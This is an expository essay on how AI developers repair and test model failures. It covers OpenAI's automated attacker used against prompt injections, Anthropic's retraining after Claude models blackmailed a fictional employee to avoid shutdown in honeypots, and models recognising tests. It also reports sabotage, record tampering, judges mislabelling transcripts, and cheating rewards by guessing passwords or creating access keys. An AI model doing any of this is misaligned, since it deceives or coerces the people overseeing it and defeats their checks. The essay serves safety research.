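After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to directly repair GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red generated injections for the models' reinforcement learning.

They held several kinds of failure out of training, which is much more careful than a random split. They measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding, where a model works on software with access to files and other tools.

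| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | The stronger attacks, or the whole dataset or area | Resisted between 50% and 89% |
| Repeat of the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking each model afresh | The scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, attacking each model afresh | The test environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
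| The competition's original attacks | People | The attacks and scenarios | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

The first result is the most informative about overfitting to counterexamples. GPT-5.6 had trained only on weaker attacks, and in some cases on other kinds of task, but learned to resist at least half of the held-out attacks. It must have learned something more general than how to handle the cases it had seen. However, 11 to 50 per cent of those attacks still counted as successes, though errors in the labels and grading may account for some.

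The result from the repeated competition looks much better mainly because it counts every attempt, and most attempts by any attacker fail. The stronger half of a set of attacks, by contrast, includes only attacks that have already worked unusually often. A developer could make the same model look fragile or nearly invulnerable by choosing which of these numbers to report.

An average over attempts also understates what a persistent attacker can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for indirect injections of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. If attempts on Sol were independent, an attacker with 20 of them would succeed at least once with probability

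1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20 ≈ 0.54.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer with a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have produced at least one success in about 79 per cent of cases, but it took 200 to reach 78.6 per cent. The chance of a breach therefore grows more slowly than it would with independent attempts, but a determined attacker can still succeed when the average success rate is low.

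### What the results leave open

The main weakness of the evidence is that the training and the tests both used attacks from GPT-Red. Testing on stronger attacks held back from training can show whether the repair extends to harder attacks from GPT-Red, but not whether GPT-5.6 has only learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

The human attacks are a partial answer, since GPT-Red did not help write them. But people wrote them in 2025 for older models, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. Many earlier defences looked successful until attackers adapted to them, as Rice and colleagues recount for image classifiers. A stronger test would give skilled people, or an attacker trained separately from GPT-Red, plenty of time to attack GPT-5.6 itself.

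It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with earlier models that differ from it in many other ways. Some of those models had also trained on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. On OpenAI's existing collection of injections for web search and function calling, the share resisted had already risen from 42.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 69.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, and it reached 91.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller experiment with fixed and learning attackers is better evidence of cause and effect, because only the attacker changed.

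OpenAI checked whether the model had become safer only by doing less. It found no loss of ordinary abilities and no sign that the model was simply refusing legitimate requests.

The repair does not seem to have helped much against attacks other than injections. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving harmful help, often over several messages. According to the system card, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and long conversations, so this result is roughly what one would expect if Sol learned mainly from the kinds of failure it was shown.

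### Later models

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. OpenAI retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier periods, which can show whether past repairs still work. It then ran new searches with its latest automated attackers, which can show whether the model resists attacks designed for it. OpenAI also says that Astra gives safer answers to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement probably didn't come only from greater caution.

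Anthropic's results for the Claude 5 family are less uniform. Claude Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in the browser tests described at the start. Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, but Anthropic found it broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in overall robustness to attacks on agents. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic. Robustness can evidently slip from one version to the next, so developers have to repeat the old tests on every new model, even when they haven't deliberately changed the behaviour they repaired earlier.

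## Repairing a failure that is a symptom of a wider fault

Training GPT-5.6 Sol on injections seems to have done little against jailbreaks, which is acceptable if the developer wanted to fix only injections. But some failures are symptoms of a wider fault, and training on the symptom can remove it while leaving the fault in place. Anthropic faced this problem when its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) how they looked for the cause and what they trained later models on.

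### The failed test

The tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a study of AI agents that harm the people they work for in order to protect themselves or reach a goal. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown. Models from many developers made this threat, and Claude Opus 4 made it up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same repair.

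No real person was blackmailed, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. But the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested, so it was probably not just playing along with an obvious fiction.

Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues mostly report the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of honeypot.

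### Three possible causes

They began with three explanations.

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as the training that improves Claude's abilities.
3. The safety training had a gap, so in these situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

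The third explanation seemed plausible because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. A model that had learned to behave well in conversation might treat a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continue it the way science fiction often does.

One experiment changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI was not called Claude. Its safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, though the model still misbehaved quite often under that name.

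Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change a model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. Before any chat training, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of made-up stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. They then gave it the same ordinary chat training as a comparison model, and it misbehaved significantly less than that model. If the later training had been causing the problem, a change made before it would have been less likely to help.

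They also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell during training even in the version with no special preparation, and the versions that misbehaved less at the start continued to do so. This counts against the first explanation, since training that rewarded blackmail should have made it more common. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, not the coding and other work that would be at fault under that explanation. In a similar test, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training that focused mainly on safety data. Misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, as expected if the safety data did not cover this kind of situation.

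Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the third explanation is largely right, which would make the blackmail one symptom of a gap that covered most situations in which Claude acts as an agent.

### Training on similar dilemmas

The obvious repair was to train on the test or something very close to it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's responses, used a language model to discard any in which the AI acted unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest.

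The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, although every training example showed an AI behaving well in a situation much like the test.

Next the researchers changed how the model wrote the responses. They gave it extra instructions to think carefully, work openly within established rules and object to unjust rules without breaking them. They removed these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained on only the scenario and the better response. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

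The AI behaves well in both the original and the improved responses, but for different reasons. In one original response, an AI that inspects fishing boats could sabotage a rival. It reasons mostly about how its own methods protect the boats, then declines. In one improved response, an AI could falsify its performance record to avoid being replaced. It explains why that would be dishonest, says the measure is unfair, and plans to raise this through the proper channels. A model trained on responses like the first may learn little more than which action to avoid.

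| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

### Training on advice to someone else

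The last row comes from examples that look very different from the test. In each one, a user asks for advice about a dilemma, and the AI replies in an ordinary chat. The AI has nothing to gain and no action to take.

In one example, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10 per cent of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user wonders whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 per cent. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused the blackout that led to the rule, and suggests faster approval for small, reversible measures while people keep control of the riskier ones.

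To make these examples, Claude first wrote dilemmas based on parts of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. It then improved the dilemmas and drafted replies. Finally, it reread each reply alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that part better.

That final rewriting mattered most. Without it, the trained model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. Without the step that improved the dilemmas, it misbehaved 2 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error. So examples that are far from the test work only if they also teach the right principle well.

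Training on the advice examples achieved the same score as training on the similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice examples also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit, in which an AI model looks for misbehaviour in many kinds of simulated situation. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit.

The audit result matters more than the honeypot scores, because Kutasov and colleagues used those scores to compare versions of the training data. They say that trying many versions was one of the most important parts of the work. Luck could therefore explain some of the difference between 3 and 1 per cent, but not the fall from 22 per cent.

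Other training on material unlike the failing cases also helped. Adding tool descriptions to old chat exercises made misbehaviour fall somewhat faster during reinforcement learning, even though the model never needed the tools. In another experiment, training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

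All of this work comes from one developer, and most of it was done on small and mid-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the effect changes with model size. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

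### When training on the test is reasonable

Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the honeypots risky because it can lower the test score without making the model much better in general. In terms of the earlier Bayesian argument, the training weakens the test without raising the base rate much.

They make an exception for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix. If a model trains on many versions of the jailbreak and resists new ones, the problem is largely solved, and nobody was relying on that jailbreak to learn about the model's values. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red to train against injections is closer to this case, although injections are a much broader category than a single jailbreak.

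### Two models with different repairs

Anthropic trained only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, directly on similar dilemmas. It trained Opus 4.5, which followed soon after, on the advice examples instead and never on anything resembling a honeypot.

Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfect on the original test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts, but many of those prompts were variants of a few basic scenarios, so the total makes the test sound more thorough than it was.

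Sonnet 4.5 had also become much more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test. Anthropic looked for the cause with a tool that breaks the network's activity into patterns linked to recognisable ideas. Over the course of training, patterns linked to fake or suspicious content became more active when the model read honeypot scenarios. When researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model misbehaved more in some tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such experiment raised the model's blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent.

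Even with the strongest suppression of test awareness that Anthropic tried, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and usually better. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains only part of the improvement. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool the testers, and suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

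Haiku 4.5 had the same problem. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declines to publish full honeypot results because the model recognised the honeypots so often that the results might not reflect its behaviour in real situations.

Opus 4.5 also did well on the honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, two of the three honeypot scores did not change and blackmail rose only slightly. Anthropic judged the effect noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, although the suppression methods differed.

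Even so, the new training did not stop the model from recognising tests. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5, the model mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. By the end of training, it mentioned this about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that one cause was training the model to think about why a user might be asking something, since "this is a test" is sometimes the right answer. The advice examples may have been part of that training, in which case this repair also had a side effect.

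The comparison is only suggestive, because Opus 4.5 is a larger model and Anthropic also changed other parts of its training, including some that it thought were making models more aware of tests. The controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

A perfect honeypot score is weaker evidence about newer models. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it, but later models' data may. Anthropic no longer treats the honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had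 so far been modest.

### Misbehaviour that returns in a familiar setting

A repaired model can pass its tests because it now misbehaves only in certain settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They started from emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also starts to give dangerous advice and praise Nazis.

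They tried several repairs that other researchers had proposed, including mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the same questions included an instruction to put the answer in a Python code template, the rate was 25 per cent. It was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code.

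Settings unrelated to code can also bring the behaviour back. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

Another repair was closer to what a developer would do after finding a fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The misaligned answers almost disappeared from the usual test. With the code template, they were about ten times as common, but still only 0.41 per cent, mostly on two of the eight questions. The repair removed nearly all of the fault they could measure, so the result shows that the usual test can miss remaining misalignment more than it shows that such training fails.

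The third method, inoculation prompting, is meant to prevent the fault during training. The developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then leaves it out when the model is in use. When the added instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the trained model behaved well without any instruction. But it gave misaligned answers when told to be a "truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, where models train on their own responses and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features reduced the problem in their experiments but did not remove it.

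Their experiments are small, and because they had planted the fault themselves, they knew which settings to try. A developer who doesn't know where a fault came from could easily miss the setting that triggers it. They also point to a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The training used chats, and the models then behaved perfectly in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misbehaviour remained in some tests where they worked as agents. This is much the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude 4, and a developer could have looked for it by testing the repair outside chat.

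### When documents about good AI have little effect

OpenAI had less success than Anthropic in changing a model's expectations of AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and later training, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

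The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In more varied chat tests, the two versions given documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, they showed no significant difference overall. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents.

The blackmail test was a partial exception, since the model given documents about good AIs did better on it than the model given documents about bad ones. But the model given documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make alignment more prominent to the model.

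These results do not directly contradict Anthropic's, because the training differed in at least two important ways. OpenAI's documents mostly described what AIs did in fictional scenarios, whereas many of Anthropic's discussed the principles in Claude's constitution. OpenAI also left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Anthropic's improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness.

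*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that documents and examples work better together. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one set, the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the other, that they were American. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

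The same method worked on a version of the agentic misalignment tests. Li and colleagues trained two open models on documents explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and then on simple conversations that showed good behaviour. Misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough example conversations that included reasoning, so the documents may help less when a developer has plenty of good examples.

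OpenAI's result may therefore mean that documents work but need good examples after them. A large amount of training in mathematics and coding may also wear away the effect. Trying OpenAI's training with Anthropic's documents would help settle the question, but nobody has done this.

### New failures in other settings

By the summer of 2026, recent Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in the original tests. Lynch and colleagues looked for other ways AI agents misbehave and found several.

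In one scenario, an AI agent works on an experiment that it considers wrong because the experiment may stop another AI from withdrawing its consent to training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did this, but Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in eight runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, and both told the team each time. In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a payment from investors. Opus 4.6 tampered with the company's records in eight of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 in one.

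In a third test, models judged transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on moral grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage such refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of cases. When it said that they would discourage the behaviour in compliant transcripts instead, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. An explicit option to decline reduced the wrong labels under the first prompt to 16.7 per cent.

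Lynch and colleagues deliberately adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so these rates do not show how often agents misbehave in real use. The rates are also a poor guide to which company's models are safest. For example, the judging test used refusals that Claude models are especially likely to approve of. Still, a perfect score on the blackmail test did not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

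It is harder to say whether the new failures have the same cause as the old one. The blackmailing models were protecting themselves or their goals, while the judges were usually protecting behaviour they thought was right. Training a model to reason about its values might even encourage it to act on those values when it should only object. This is speculation, because the study includes no Claude model from before Opus 4.5 for comparison. But the possibility matters for repair, because Kutasov and colleagues used a language model to choose training examples and Claude to rewrite them. A judge that distorts its labels to protect its values could pass that habit on to the repaired model.

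### Telling a narrow fault from a symptom

Kutasov and colleagues now follow a standard process for failures like this. They propose a cause, test it with small experiments, look for a repair that also improves results on a test unlike the training data, and watch for unexpected changes when they use the repair in a full training run. They run the small experiments before choosing the training data, and several of these experiments would work for other failures.

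| Check | Suggests a narrow fault | Suggests a wider fault |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording, setting and type of harm, one at a time | The failure disappears after a small change | The failure survives most changes |
| Repeat a small training run without the data under suspicion | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
| Train a copy on close variants and test it on distant cases | The distant cases were fine from the start | The close cases improve but the distant ones do not |
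| Train a copy on distant examples that teach the principle | The failure remains | The failure becomes less common |

None of these checks is decisive. If removing some data makes the failure disappear, that data may still have caused other, unnoticed failures, as insecure code does. Distant examples may also fail to repair the model because they are badly written. Without the final rewriting, the advice examples would have reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 19 per cent, and a researcher who saw that result might have concluded that the blackmail was a narrow fault.

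To apply the first check to the browser agent that sent the resignation letter, a developer could move the hidden instruction from an email to a calendar entry, change its style, and replace the resignation with a harmless request. If the agent obeys only when the text imitates one kind of system message, training on many such messages is reasonable. If it obeys almost anything it reads, the resignation letter is a symptom of a wider fault, and the training should teach the agent whose instructions to follow. The developer can do all this with the failures already set aside for repair, without using the held-out ones.

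When the checks are inconclusive, it is probably safer to treat the fault as wide. If the fault is narrow and the broader training doesn't fix it, the original test will still fail, so the developer will know. A developer who treats a wide fault as narrow may see the test pass and stop looking.

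## Judging whether a repair has worked

A repaired model will usually pass the test it failed before, even if the underlying fault remains. To find out what the repair achieved, the developer needs tests that differ increasingly from the cases used in the repair, and separate tests of behaviour that should not have changed.

### What to test, and in what order

For the browser agent that sent the resignation letter, the checks could run as follows.

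1. The original email. If the agent still obeys it, the repair has failed. If not, the agent may only have memorised the email.
2. Close variants, such as the same instruction from another sender or in other words. Passing these rules out simple memorisation.
3. Held-out failures of the same kind, here other injections in emails. These show whether the agent resists attacks it did not train on.
4. Cases with the same suspected cause but a different surface, such as a spreadsheet comment that tells the agent to share a private file. An agent that passes has probably learned whose instructions to follow.
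5. A fresh search by people or models that had no part in the repair. They may try attacks that the repair team never thought of.
6. Behaviour that should not have changed. The agent should still act on an email when the user asks it to, and still help with harmless requests that look risky.

If an agent fails an early check that takes few resources, the developer can postpone the checks that take more. The developer also needs the unrepaired model's results on every check for comparison.

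Testing for the same cause in a new setting can show that a fault is much more widespread than it first appeared. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer-use exercises opened on a login screen but supplied no password. The model could earn rewards by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic tested for this behaviour in exercises that had not shown the flaw during training. All its production models guessed passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20 per cent of them. In a wider audit, Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use exercises rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed these exercises from future training until it could improve them.

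Anthropic had looked for such openings beforehand, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them all. A new search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a repair has worked if the searcher is much less capable than the people or models likely to attack the system.

A perfect score on a test is stronger evidence that a repair worked if the model's training contained nothing similar, so it also matters when the developer built the test. OpenAI based one test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it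 had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and the incident.

Developers need to measure needless refusals as well as harmful replies. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, the general release of the same model as Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 94.7 per cent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's own chat application, which adds safety instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.5 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 per cent of harmless ones. The improvement is probably worth the added refusals, but a developer who tested only harmful requests would not know that refusals had increased.

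### Reading the results together

| Outcome | Original case and close variants | Held-out failures of the same kind | Same cause, different surface | Fresh search | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised case | Passes the original, fails variants | Fails | Fails | Soon finds the old failure again | Unchanged |
| Narrow fix | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails | Finds related failures | Unchanged |
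| General fix | Passes | Passes | Passes | Finds few failures, with more effort | Unchanged |
| Fix with collateral damage | Passes | Usually passes | Varies | Varies | Worse, for example more needless refusals |
| Model recognises the test | Passes | Passes | Passes | Finds little in artificial settings and more in realistic ones | Looks unchanged in tests |

Real results are rarely this clear-cut. A drop in the pass rate from 98 per cent on close variants to 93 per cent on distant cases still suggests a general fix, whereas a drop to 30 per cent suggests a narrow one. Collateral damage can occur with any of the other outcomes.

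The hardest outcomes to tell apart are a general fix and a model that recognises the test, because more tests of the same sort will not distinguish them.

### When the model recognises the test

Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always put it into words. Anthropic checked the internal activity of the earlier Mythos Preview for signs of it. A summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness* reports that this model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It said so in about 1.1 per cent of individual turns, and its internal activity suggested unspoken awareness in another 6.5 per cent, so someone reading only the text would have missed most of it.

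Repair can make this problem worse. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied ways to reduce scheming. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that models often became more aware of being evaluated, which can reduce visible scheming without changing a model's aims.

But recognising a test does not always improve the score. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine transcripts from Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language. In some, the model seemed to think the situation was fake and was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, it seemed to recognise a test, did not mention it and behaved well. So a failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. Anthropic did not consider these findings signs of significant misalignment.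 Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they do not show how common such cases are.

A developer who suspects that a model recognises the tests can repeat them while suppressing its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, or compare the results with behaviour in real use. Anthropic starts some simulated tests from real internal sessions, but it limits this because relying on them too much could overfit the tests to one situation, and a session recorded with one model does not look natural to another. Anthropic also lists very long tasks, groups of agents and non-English languages among the weak spots of its automated audit.

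### How much a clean result shows

Suppose that a repaired agent passes all of *n* tests, and that the tests are independent random draws from the situations it will meet. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

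Sixty trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 5 per cent, and 300 put it below about 1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. Sixty trials can miss an infrequent failure, since an agent that fails on one task in 50 would still pass all 60 about 30 per cent of the time.

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a repair has fixed a very rare failure. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. To show that a repair had brought a failure rate below 0.01 per cent, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, but Anthropic's automated audit runs about 4,100 investigations per model. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

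The trials also have to be independent. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains that the honeypot tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. If a model passes or fails all the variants of a scenario together, the tests amount to only three trials. A perfect score would then leave open a failure rate of up to 63 per cent, however many variants the developer ran.

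An attacker breaks a further assumption by choosing inputs to make the model fail. Suppose one in 1,000 possible attacks works. A developer who tries 300 at random has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The failure rate under attack could approach 100 per cent, although the average over all possible attacks is 0.1 per cent.

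A red team's search gives better evidence about attackers, but only about those no stronger than the team. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly argues that an estimate of the risk of undiscovered security flaws holds for an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a search tool no more efficient than the tester's.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The failures that a red team finds can also help a developer estimate how many it missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers began using this method in 1992 for inspections, in which people read documents or code to look for faults.

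Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the kinds that exist, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together, the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain. The estimate is rough because chance affects the overlap. With nine kinds in common, the estimated total would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

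The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the teams work independently and every kind is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 200 kinds, 50 easy to find and 150 hard. The first team finds 30 easy kinds and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 18 easy and 12 hard. By chance, they would share about 11 easy kinds and one hard one, so the estimate would still be 100, half the true number. Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low, because a kind that neither team can see adds nothing to either list. Red teams that read the same research and use the same models should therefore treat the estimate as a likely minimum. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate can instead be too high, because their lists will overlap little.

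Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested capture-recapture estimates on documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA inspected requirements for systems such as a cash machine and a parking garage. The researchers then calculated an estimate for every possible group of inspectors. Most were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and estimates could be far too low. With four or five, the best methods, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions, and propose using experience from earlier inspections to correct the estimates.

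A different method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful attacks by kind, and 10 of them are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next success will be new is about 10/200, or 5 per cent. If one of the 200 attacks is removed at random, the chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind is exactly 10/200. The next success is compared with 200 attacks instead of 199, so its chance of being new is nearly the same. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

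In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for 8.2 months in total. The fuzzer bases new inputs on the results of earlier ones, so the inputs are not a random sample, but the estimates still became more accurate as the tests went on. This is encouraging for red-teaming, where attackers also learn from earlier attempts. But it is harder to decide whether two attacks are of the same kind than to check whether two inputs take the same path through a program.

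The 5 per cent applies only to whoever produced the list. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer may often trigger a defect that users rarely encounter. A list of users' failures therefore gives a better estimate of what users will experience. The estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, it was below the true value in 47 per cent of samples of 25 reports.

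If a developer recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough, each recalculation adds another chance of stopping early because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a method that resembles betting.

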